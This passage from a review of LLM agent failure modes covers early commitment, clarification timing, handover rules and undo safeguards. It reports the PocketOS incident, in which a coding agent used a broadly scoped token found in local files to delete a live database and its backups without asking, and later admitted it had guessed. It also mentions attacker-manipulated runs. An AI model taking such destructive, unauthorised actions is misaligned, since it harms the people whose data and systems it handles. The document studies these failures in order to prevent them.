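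### Fixing on one partner

In the experiments above, the researchers planted the misleading start. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, studied agents whose own choices misled them. An agent has to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two partners. Partner A is right 60% of the time and partner B 50%. The agent starts knowing nothing about them, and before each choice it sees how often it has asked each one and how often each was right.

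Choi and colleagues ran this 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three models tended to pick one partner, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and stay with it to the end. They did this even though the prompt included a warning that a partner with very few attempts might be underexplored. GPT-5 tried both partners somewhat more than the others. Qwen2.5-7B often gave nearly all its questions to partner A, even when A was right only 10% of the time and B was right 50% of the time.

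An agent can get stuck like this even if it updates correctly on all the evidence it sees. Suppose it tries each partner once and from then on always picks the one with the better record. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that A gets its first question wrong and B gets its first one right. A's record is then 0% and B's can never fall to zero, so the agent never asks A again and never collects the evidence that A is better. Choi and colleagues prove that such an agent's losses can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

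A standard remedy is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which favours seldom-tried options in the same way as FLARE's search formula. At round t the agent picks the partner with the highest

μ + √(log t / n)

where μ is the partner's success rate so far and n is the number of times the agent has asked it. Suppose that after ten rounds A has been right in 5 of 8 attempts and B in 1 of 2. A scores 0.63 + 0.54 = 1.16 and B scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the agent should try B again. As the attempts add up, the bonuses shrink and the success rates decide.

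Choi and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and partners that were right 60% and 40% of the time. They counted a run as stuck if the agent chose the worse partner in most of the last ten rounds. With the ordinary prompt, half the runs got stuck, which is no better than picking a partner by coin toss at the start. Putting the formula in the prompt reduced the share of stuck runs to 23%. When a calculator worked out the scores and the model only had to read them, no runs got stuck. The model could evidently follow the rule but couldn't reliably do the arithmetic. They ran this comparison only on Qwen2.5-7B, so it may not explain why GPT-5 settles early.

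Settling on one partner sometimes does little or no harm. The models did it just as readily when both partners were equally good, and the choice didn't matter. If A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, an agent that always asks B loses only five right answers on average. Even 25 questions to each partner wouldn't reliably show which is better, since B would get at least as many right as A more than a quarter of the time.

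The habit hurt performance more in a larger test, where ten agents each held a different passage and had to find out which of the others had useful ones. Choi and colleagues reshuffled the passages for every question, so no single partner stayed the right choice. The agents still tended to return to the same one, and they did worse than agents that chose partners at random. In another test, GPT-5 could consult three models but chose Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Choosing partners with a more elaborate version of the UCB rule improved results in both tests.

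### Known and suspected causes

The controlled experiments show that the order of results, a history of dead ends and a user's guess can each push an agent towards a wrong reading or keep it there. They provide less evidence about what happens inside the model.

Okcu and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning at many points in a text maze and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling about halfway through the reasoning. When the written reasoning announced a choice, the preferred move had almost always settled first, typically more than 500 tokens earlier.

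The researchers then edited the model's reasoning. Adding a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct usually changed its preferred move. This worked every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. Since written reasoning can change the model's choice, it is plausible that an assumption an agent writes down at step two affects what it does at step twenty, but the experiment covered only single moves by one small model and didn't test this.

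Okcu and colleagues had less success when they edited the model's internal activity directly. Shifting the activity in the direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random shift of the same size. They can predict from this activity how committed the model is to a decision, but they haven't found what causes it to commit.

Training may be another cause. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning at eleven evenly spaced points and asked for an answer at each. If the answers matched the final one from the start, the model had probably decided before it reasoned. Such reasoning contained more logical flaws on all four sets of questions. On commonsense questions it averaged 0.47 flaws per answer, compared with 0.17 when confidence rose gradually.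 On graduate-level science questions the difference was small, 2.78 compared with 2.50.

Gai and colleagues also saw the problem develop while training a small model on arithmetic puzzles by rewarding correct answers. At some stages of training, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only the answer. When told to write out its reasoning, one such version got 59% of the puzzles right, while a version that had kept reasoning got 98%. They argue that a model seldom reasons gradually to an answer on hard problems, so the training has little good reasoning to reinforce. The model solved these puzzles without tools, and nobody has yet shown that the same training makes tool-using agents hold on to early readings. The short-sighted choices behind myopic traps could produce similar behaviour.

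Models sometimes abandon their first view. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked models' beliefs as they chose batches of experiments. Most of the prior belief seems to have disappeared after the first step, and the data ruled out the researchers' suspicion that the models were sticking to their priors. In that setting the model presumably receives new results whatever it believes, whereas a search agent may never find the document that contradicts its first view.

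### Detecting that an agent has settled

A model's text may announce a choice long after the model has made it, so researchers look for earlier signs. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses early commitment to an answer to detect shortcuts in written reasoning. Mehta and Datta look at the model's internal state instead. Their measure works as follows:

1. Run the agent on the same question ten times, with some randomness so that the runs can differ.
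2. In each run, go to the fourth step, or turn of the agent loop. Record the model's hidden state at the last token it writes there. This is a list of 8,192 numbers that represents the text so far, which they take from the middle of the network.
3. Compare every pair of runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Ten runs give 45 pairs.
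4. Average the results.

In symbols, for n runs with hidden states h₁ to hₙ,

similarity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where the sum covers each pair once. A high value means that the runs have reached similar internal states by step 4.

Mehta and Datta then checked whether such runs also behave alike. They measured how much the number of steps varied between finished runs of the same question, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. By this measure, runs of 12 and 13 steps are stable, while runs of 5 and 25 are variable. For Llama 3.1 70B on 94 questions that require looking things up, the correlation between the similarity of states and the variability in steps was −0.35. Questions with more similar states tended to have more stable runs, but similarity accounts for only about 12% of the variation. Two other models showed the same pattern, and Llama's correlation was stronger,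 at −0.83, on a second set of questions.

Much of the signal in the hidden states seems to come from what the agents read. Runs that retrieve the same documents will tend to have similar hidden states and to behave similarly afterwards. Overlap in retrieved text predicted stability better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the hidden states added no detectable predictive power. A developer could measure the overlap from ordinary logs, without access to the model's internals.

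The signal also disappears on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful. The correlation was −0.57 for easy questions but −0.02 for hard ones, and Mehta and Datta don't know why.

Even where the measure works, it can't show that an agent is wrong or that it settled too early. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer. Testing directly for settling too early would require giving a settled agent evidence that should change its course and observing how it responds, which these experiments don't do.

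Mehta and Datta also built a monitor that uses partial runs to predict whether the agent's behaviour on a question will be stable. With three runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.81, meaning that it would rank a stable question and a variable one correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.94) and appears to come from an easier version of the task that leaves out the middle 60% of questions. The monitor might help identify which questions need more runs or human review. But it requires several runs of the same task, so an agent that makes real payments or deletions would have to do the extra runs in a test environment.

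The final test compared three versions of the agent. After the third step, one received an instruction to commit to a strategy and not change it, another received filler text of the same length, and the third received no added text.

| Added text | Similarity at step 4 | Variability in number of steps | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
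| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variability by 28% compared with the filler and by 15% compared with the ordinary agent, but the 15% reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction didn't make the agent more accurate. The filler made the internal states more similar, while behaviour became, if anything, more variable. This suggests that similarity can rise just because the runs contain the same added text.

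The ordinary agent consistently gave the same wrong answer to four of the 100 questions, and it was still consistently wrong on all four when instructed to commit. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction in general, because it can reinforce a mistaken reading.

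## When to ask the user or hand the decision over

A user can often correct a misreading in one sentence, as long as the agent asks in time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that, while writing a quarterly report, spends 30 actions building a table before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The user could have answered a question at step two just as quickly, and the answer would have saved nearly all of that work.

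### Why a question loses value

Gulati and colleagues express the loss as a bound on the value of an answer that arrives at time t:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the value of having the answer at the start. C(t), the commitment, is the share of the work that already depends on the missing fact. If the answer would have raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points at the start, and half of the work now depends on a guess about that fact, the answer can add at most 20 points.

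This is a simple model, not a theorem. It assumes the agent can't redo work, although an agent with time left could rebuild the table. Gulati and colleagues define C(t) as a share of the actions taken so far, which can't be quite right. If the first action depended on the goal, C(t) would be 1 immediately and the answer would already be worthless. The bound makes more sense if C(t) is a share of the whole task.

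Some facts were expected to lose their value faster than others. The goal shapes almost every step, so a wrong guess about it should spread quickly. The location of the data affects only the steps that use the data, and the agent may find it by looking around.

Later work suffers when it rests on an undetected error. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code from the one before. A request failed about twice as often when an earlier one had left a mistake behind. Project difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agents started from the original developers' code. Telling the agents after each failure that something was wrong, and allowing one repair, raised the share of chains completed from 51% to 59%.

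### Taking facts out of complete tasks

To measure what an answer is worth, researchers need tasks in which they know exactly what is missing. *LHAW* describes a way to make them from existing tests:

1. A language model splits a complete instruction into pieces. It labels each piece as a goal, a constraint (such as a budget), an input (such as a file's location) or context (such as which team "the team" means). It also scores how critical the piece is and how easily an agent could guess it, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability).
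2. A program deletes one or two pieces or replaces them with vaguer words.
3. Agents attempt the incomplete task several times. The missing fact is outcome-critical if they always fail, divergent if their results vary, and benign if they always succeed. The researchers discard cases where the deletion has merely created a different valid task, for instance by asking for all users instead of those aged 18 to 34.

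This produced 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests tool use on real servers, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code.

Asking questions recovered much of the performance lost to the deletions. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete tasks without asking and 78% when it could question a simulated user. It had solved 100% of the complete versions, partly because the researchers kept only tasks that it and two other models could solve. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91% when it could ask, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its trials and stayed at 79%.

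Vague wording could do more harm than missing information. Agents often guessed confidently at what "the file" meant, but when a detail was removed entirely, it was sometimes obvious that something was missing.

Extra questions brought diminishing returns. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its MCP-Atlas trials and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but both gained 32 points. Over 300 trials, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions when the prompt described the user as a busy executive, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 16.7 points. It asked 186 under the original prompt and gained 23.3 points. When the prompt described a supervisor who was waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6 points. The first 62 extra questions added about 0.11 points each, and the next 80 about 0.03 each.

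Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), success peaked at a moderate limit on questions and levelled off or fell at higher limits. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents that write database queries stop asking questions before they have resolved every ambiguity. But when the agents were told to ask more, a growing share of their questions were about minor points or things the user couldn't answer.

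### Supplying the answer at different times

Gulati and colleagues took 84 of the LHAW tasks and supplied the missing fact themselves, so that the results wouldn't depend on whether the agent asked for it. They removed the tool for asking questions and inserted a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through the run, based on the average length of the model's runs with complete instructions. They also ran every task under two other conditions, one with complete instructions and one in which the missing fact was never supplied.

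GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were tested on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 only on MCP-Atlas. Each model had three attempts at every version of a task. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded, and n is the number of model-task pairs.

| Missing fact | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas (n = 18) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
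| Input, MCP-Atlas (n = 28) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro (n = 21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro (n = 24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro (n = 31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, knowing the goal from the start added 40 points. An answer about the goal 10% of the way through the run still added 38, so according to the bound, at most 5% of the work could have depended on a wrong guess. At 30% the answer added 10 points, which raises the limit to 75%, and at 50% it added 4, which raises it to 90%. By 70% it added nothing. These are only upper limits, because Gulati and colleagues didn't measure commitment directly. Later answers may also have helped less because the agents were bad at changing course.

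Across all the MCP-Atlas tasks, waste (actions taken before the answer that never appear in runs with complete instructions) was 38.4% at the first point and 39.7% at the second. That small rise can't easily explain why the goal answer lost most of its value in between. These runs are also short, at 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means after the first action or two.

Answers about inputs lost value more slowly in absolute terms. Gulati and colleagues conclude that these answers stay useful until about halfway through a task, but the MCP-Atlas figures support this only weakly. An input answer given 30% or 50% of the way through added 3 points out of a possible 24, which is about one of the 28 combinations. By 30%, the input answer had also lost a larger share of its initial value than the goal answer had. The SWE-Bench Pro figures support the conclusion better, since an input answer halfway through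 still added 16 points out of 20.

Clarification can still help late in a task. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gulati and colleagues found that constraint answers arriving 90% of the way through gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for no answer, and goal and input answers also stayed well above that baseline. These results contradict the claim in their abstract that any kind of clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking. The clearest sign of harm is the input answer at 90% on MCP-Atlas, but that difference amounts to about two combinations.

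Late answers may help more in programming because an agent can revise code at any time, whereas the bound assumes it can't. But some of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks take only one action, so all five answers, including the "late" ones, arrive at the same moment.

The samples are small throughout. For goals, the drop from 0.78 to 0.50 means 9 successes instead of 14, and the same tasks recur with different models. On TheAgentCompany, models succeeded on only 20% of the goal tasks even with complete instructions, so timing could have little effect there. Gulati and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit only when the missing fact was outcome-critical, and only up to 30% of the way through the run.

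They also argue that the effects come from the tasks rather than from particular models, because the models' results on TheAgentCompany were closely correlated. But the correlation is between the models' success on each task, so it would be high if the same tasks were hard for all the models, even if timing made no difference.

### When models ask without being forced to

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran 100 sessions with each on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the MCP-Atlas results apply here, most of these questions came too late to settle the goal.

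The prompt behind these rates warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, so they weren't asking entirely on their own initiative. The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In the *LHAW* experiments, the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of their trials on TheAgentCompany. The two studies used different selections of tasks, but it isn't clear what caused such a large gap.

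Newer models still rarely ask questions in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models on web tasks for simulated users, who phrased each request in their own words and sometimes left out details. In 3,330 runs the models asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every five runs, and only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

The researchers then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, which didn't improve its average completion score on the users' requests (0.434 before, 0.421 after). On tasks that involved taking an action, when the agent had the original complete instructions, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't part of the task. Among the runs that scored lower than with the original instructions, the agent acted on what the user had said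 and still got something wrong in 59.9%, while 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned, so missing details weren't the main problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train models in both when and how to ask, which may work better than requiring a question every time.

Asking matters much more when the request leaves out most of what the agent needs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 programming tasks based on freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent had to ask all its questions before it wrote any code. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking, 49% after asking and 75% when it received the full requirements. The instructions told agents to ask about details such as how the finished program should start, and the tests depended on those details, so an agent that asked nothing had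 little chance of passing.

Early questions probably can't settle everything. In the original client conversations, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter, and the rest came up later. A good question might have brought some of those out sooner, but clients may not have known them yet.

### Handing the decision over

An agent can ask for a fact and then decide for itself, or it can hand the whole decision to a person or a stronger model. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) gives the standard rule, which is that the agent should hand over the decision when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus any loss from asking.

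The database agent's 10% chance of losing 40 gives an expected loss of 4. If the data's owner would wrongly approve a deletion only 2% of the time, leaving the decision to her gives an expected loss of 0.8. Asking her adds 1, for a total of 1.8, so the agent should hand the decision over. If she knew no more than the agent, handing it over would give an expected loss of 5, and the agent should decide for itself, however unsure it was.

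Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, built a simpler version in which a small model acts by default and a large one takes over individual steps. The small model reasons, proposes an action, and gets an uncertainty score based on the probabilities it gave to the tokens of that action:

u = −(1/L) × Σ log p(yᵢ)

L is the number of tokens and p(yᵢ) is the probability of token i given everything before it. If u is above a threshold, the large model reads the history, reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The small model then continues.

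Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold by running the small model alone on 100 tasks and picking the value that would have called the large model about five times per run. The threshold therefore controls how often the agent gets help, but not its error rate.

On ALFWorld, the simulator of household tasks, Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time alone and 80.8% when it could hand steps to GPT-5.2 based on an uncertainty score. GPT-5.2 alone reached 78.3%, and the combined agent used only about 15% as many GPT-5.2 calls. But handing over a similar number of steps at random gave 77.0%, about 70% of the improvement. Handing over by uncertainty did better than random in every combination of models tested, so the score is somewhat informative, but it doesn't separate good steps from bad ones very well. On steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled as good or bad, the score ranked a bad step as more uncertain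 than a good one 68% of the time.

Most of the handovers on ALFWorld also came late in the run. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes less certain as it gets deeper into a failing attempt. By then much of the work may depend on the original mistake, so a handover can do less good.

A threshold can instead be chosen to limit the rate of mistakes. *Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents* tests this in a small grid world, where a language model turns an instruction into a goal and a planner carries it out. Some instructions are ambiguous, contradictory, invalid or empty, and the agent should decline to act on them. The researchers tried a fixed set of thresholds on calibration cases and kept those for which they could be confident that the agent would act on fewer than 5% of these unclear instructions. From those, they chose the threshold that let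 the agent act on the largest number of clear instructions.

To be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong commitments is below 5%, a developer needs to see none in 59 unclear instructions. On new cases the chosen threshold met the 5% target for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama, so developers would have to check it separately for each model. Having a model decide every step used far more tokens and didn't improve the choice between acting and declining.

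Any such threshold depends on the agent being unsure when it is wrong. An agent that has settled on a wrong reading may be confident about each step that follows from it. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, coding agents were right only 53% of the time when judging whether finished code was correct, barely better than guessing.

Even an accurate estimate of the risk of failure doesn't show whether intervening would help. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail, even though a quick question would rescue one and nothing would rescue the other. They recommend estimating how much a particular intervention would improve the outcome, and intervening when the improvement outweighs the downsides. An agent that hands over the decision whenever the risk is high will tend to ask for help when it is already too late.

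### Deferring the decision without deferring the question

An agent can ask the user about a decision before it has to make it. When the user tells the database agent to "move" the data, the agent doesn't need to decide whether to delete the original until the copy is finished. But it can ask at the start, so that the user can reply while the data is being copied.

If the database agent postpones the deletion without asking anyone, it may learn nothing new, and it is then worse off than if it had deleted the original at once. Deferring the decision helps only if the agent uses the time to find something out, which means asking the user when only the user knows the answer.

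The question can also wait, as long as no work depends on the answer. The data has to be copied whether or not the user wants the original deleted, so C(t) stays at zero until the deletion and the answer keeps its full value. But every step from the copying onwards depends on the choice of server. An agent that isn't sure which server the user meant should ask before it starts, or first do the work that would be the same on either server. Being able to do that work first is another advantage of leaving the order of a plan open.

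Some questions are better left until the agent has looked around. An agent that looks through a database may find the customer table by itself and not need to interrupt anyone. If it asks before looking, it also risks asking about the wrong thing.

If the agent lacks a fact, it should ask whoever has it, and if it lacks the skill to use the facts it has, it should hand the decision over. A larger model may plan a report better, for example, but it can't tell from the same history which quarters the user meant. The user can explain that, but as Lin and colleagues note, asking users for facts they may not know takes up their time without settling anything.

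*SafeCommit* (2026) puts these choices in a sensible order. The agent acts if some action is safe under every possibility it hasn't ruled out. Otherwise, it runs the most useful check available and reassesses whether any action is safe. It defers or hands the decision over only when no remaining check is worth running.

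## Actions that cannot be undone: checking first and keeping a way back

In April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent made a single call to the hosting provider, Railway, which erased the database and Railway's backups of it within nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing.*

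The agent had been doing a routine task in the company's test environment when its login details didn't match. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of stopping to ask. According to Crane's account in Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent had found an access token with broad permissions in local files, Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying.

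Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that Railway, the provider, restored the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The agent and its owner could not reverse the deletion themselves.

Most of the harm might not have happened if the agent had checked what the volume held before deleting it, or if Railway had kept a copy that the same call didn't delete.

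### Which actions an agent can take back

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes, which resemble categories that database researchers introduced in the 1980s. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Some, such as creating a file, can be undone exactly. Others can't be undone exactly, but the agent can compensate for them at some loss, for instance by cancelling a booking for a fee or sending a correction after a mistaken email. The rest, such as deleting the only copy of something, are final.

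The Reversibility Classes specification in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) and the system in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) apply similar classes to each tool call before it runs.

| Kind of action | Reversibility Classes | POLAR score |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | R0: act | Not checked |
| Exactly undoable | R1: act, then notify the user | w |
| Undoable within a limit | No separate class | w if the limit still holds, otherwise 0 |
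| Compensable at a loss | R2: ask, or use a pre-approved budget | w × (1 − loss) |
| Recoverable only with outside help or open-ended effort | R3: ask every time | No separate tier |
| Final | R4: never act without authorisation | 0 |

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how confident the person who wrote the rule is that the undo works.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for R1. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion fails the second condition, since only Railway could restore the data. A sent email fails the third, because deleting the sender's copy doesn't change what the recipient has read.

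A developer can move some actions down to R1 by saving the state before they run. The software must confirm that the saved copy exists before it runs the action. If saving fails, the action keeps its stricter class. An unclassified tool counts as R4.

Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the action. It scores each undo step and uses the lowest score for the whole sequence. It blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if no complete sequence exists. For example, if a booking can be cancelled with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the booking goes through. With a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the booking. If the same plan also included an action that cannot be undone, the whole plan would score 0.

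### How well the classes work

Nobody has measured either system's accuracy by comparing its classifications with independent judgements of what people could actually undo. Waghmare and Sufi's software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules, so the result shows only that the software follows them.

The registry's classifications did much less well under review. Sufi rated 148 of the 536 tools in the registry, and only 75 of the ratings matched. Of the rest, 67 were stricter than the registry's and 6 were more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry listed as exactly restorable, but the review put only two tools in that class. The ratings aren't independent evidence, since an AI proposed most of them and Sufi approved those in batches. Still, the direction of the disagreements suggests that people drafting such a registry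 may overestimate how much an agent can undo.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see where their software would have asked for approval. In 29 of them, an attacker had manipulated the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The software would have paused all 29 actions, while a rule of asking before every write would have paused 18. The software would have paused the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible data leak, not because it makes finer distinctions between kinds of write.

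In 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, about as often as the simple rule (1,895 times). Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. Someone who installed the software with these settings would get the protection, but much of their ordinary work would stall while waiting for approval.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Qwen3-8B's score on the airline tasks rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but gpt-oss-120B's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, did worse with POLAR in all three settings.

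POLAR's gains may come from blocking nearly all changes. In one test, Kang and colleagues removed all the undo rules that mattered for the airline, which left POLAR close to a blanket ban on changes. It scored 0.087 above the unguarded agent, compared with 0.080 when the rules were in place. Blocking most changes presumably does little harm to a weak agent, which often makes wrong ones, but more harm to a stronger agent, because more of its changes are right.

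In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns of delivered items, which many customers legitimately want. Kang and colleagues suspect that these refusals explain the losses, but they didn't label which blocked actions were harmful, so they can't give a false-alarm rate.

A better threshold alone would not solve the problem, because whether an agent should wait depends partly on the chance of a mistake, which neither system estimates. They estimate only how much of the loss would be recoverable. When a customer has clearly asked to return a pair of shoes, a mistake is very unlikely, so the agent has little reason to wait even if the return is final. POLAR's score is also a proportion, so it treats a 10% loss the same on a cheap booking as on an expensive one.

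### Checking that a command is valid

A simple program can find some mechanical errors. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks terminal commands before an agent runs them. It checks that the syntax is correct, that the named program exists and that that program's help text lists the options in the command. The test used 9,930 commands, a fifth of them valid.

| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
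|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, skipping one ambiguous form of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks are exact, so they never flag a valid command. All the false alarms came from existing options that the checker had failed to extract from the help text. Skipping the ambiguous options missed no errors here because none of the artificial errors involved them, but real errors might.

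A 10% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when most commands are valid. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the three checks would catch about 48 of them but also flag 95 valid commands, so about two in three alarms would be false. Althoubi sensibly suggests blocking a command only when it fails an exact check, and otherwise warning the agent. The checks take about 2.5 milliseconds per command once the program has read the help text.

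Invalid commands often return an error message that the agent can respond to, but an edit in the wrong place may produce no message. Althoubi tested several ways for an agent to specify a change to a file. When the agent gave line numbers and the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, the edit silently corrupted the file 99.1% of the time. When the agent instead quoted the exact text it wanted to replace, the quote in effect checked that the file was still as the agent remembered it, and an outdated edit failed harmlessly because the text no longer matched.

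These checks test only whether an action is valid, not whether the user wants it. The call that deleted PocketOS's database was valid, so a checker of this kind would have allowed it.

### Checking what an action takes for granted

A request to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation fits that name. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, start from the linguistic theory of presupposition, which studies what a sentence takes for granted. They propose that an agent may act only if every claim behind the action meets one of three conditions:

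- The agent has seen that the claim holds, for instance because a search that lists every match returned only one reservation.
- The agent has asked the user about it, and the user has settled the question or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- The agent has told the user about the doubt while it is still possible to undo the action.

More formally, an action is licensed if for every claim φ that it rests on

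σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Q ∩ V, or φ ∈ D

σ is the set of situations that fit everything the agent has observed, so σ ⊆ φ means the claim is true in all of them. Q contains the claims the agent has put to the user as open questions, V those the user has decided or authorised, and D those the agent has disclosed in time. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume based on the claim that the live system didn't need it. By Crane's account, the agent had neither verified this guess nor asked anyone, and after nine seconds disclosure could no longer help.

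To test how agents behave, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 requests like the one about Sophia Silva and varied the search results. The agent could search, open a record and take one irreversible action. Acting was always wrong when two records matched, because the request didn't make clear which one the user meant. The table shows how often agents acted.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
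|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked about it separately, and many mentioned it in their reasoning before acting. They were much more likely to stop when they could see both records.

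Opening the second record seems to be the important step. Agents that opened it rarely acted, while about three quarters of the others acted. Since the agents chose whether to open it, this doesn't prove that opening it stopped them from acting. But when the researchers raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, the model went from opening the second record less than 10% of the time to more than 90%. At high effort, it acted in fewer than 5% of the runs with two records but in almost every run with only one, so the extra reasoning didn't just make it more cautious overall.

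A general instruction to do only what the user's words authorised was less precise. It cut how often the earlier agents wrongly acted on a counted record from 54% to 9%, but it also made most of them noticeably less willing to act when there was only one record and nothing was wrong.

What the user says can also help or mislead the agent. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete something and said it was empty, although the tool showed one item inside. Agents that usually acted when such a claim was true still deleted it in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user didn't say it was empty. The statement apparently gave the agents something to check against the record. But adding "There is only one" to the reservation requests raised the rate of wrongful action from 65% to 78% among the agents that reliably handled a single record. These agents may check claims about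 the record they are handling but accept claims about other records without checking.

### When looking cannot help

The newest models' mistakes in the second row of the table aren't really failures of judgement. An agent's next step can depend only on its instructions and what it has read. If every permitted lookup returns the same results whether one record matches or two, the agent will act equally often in both cases until it asks a question.

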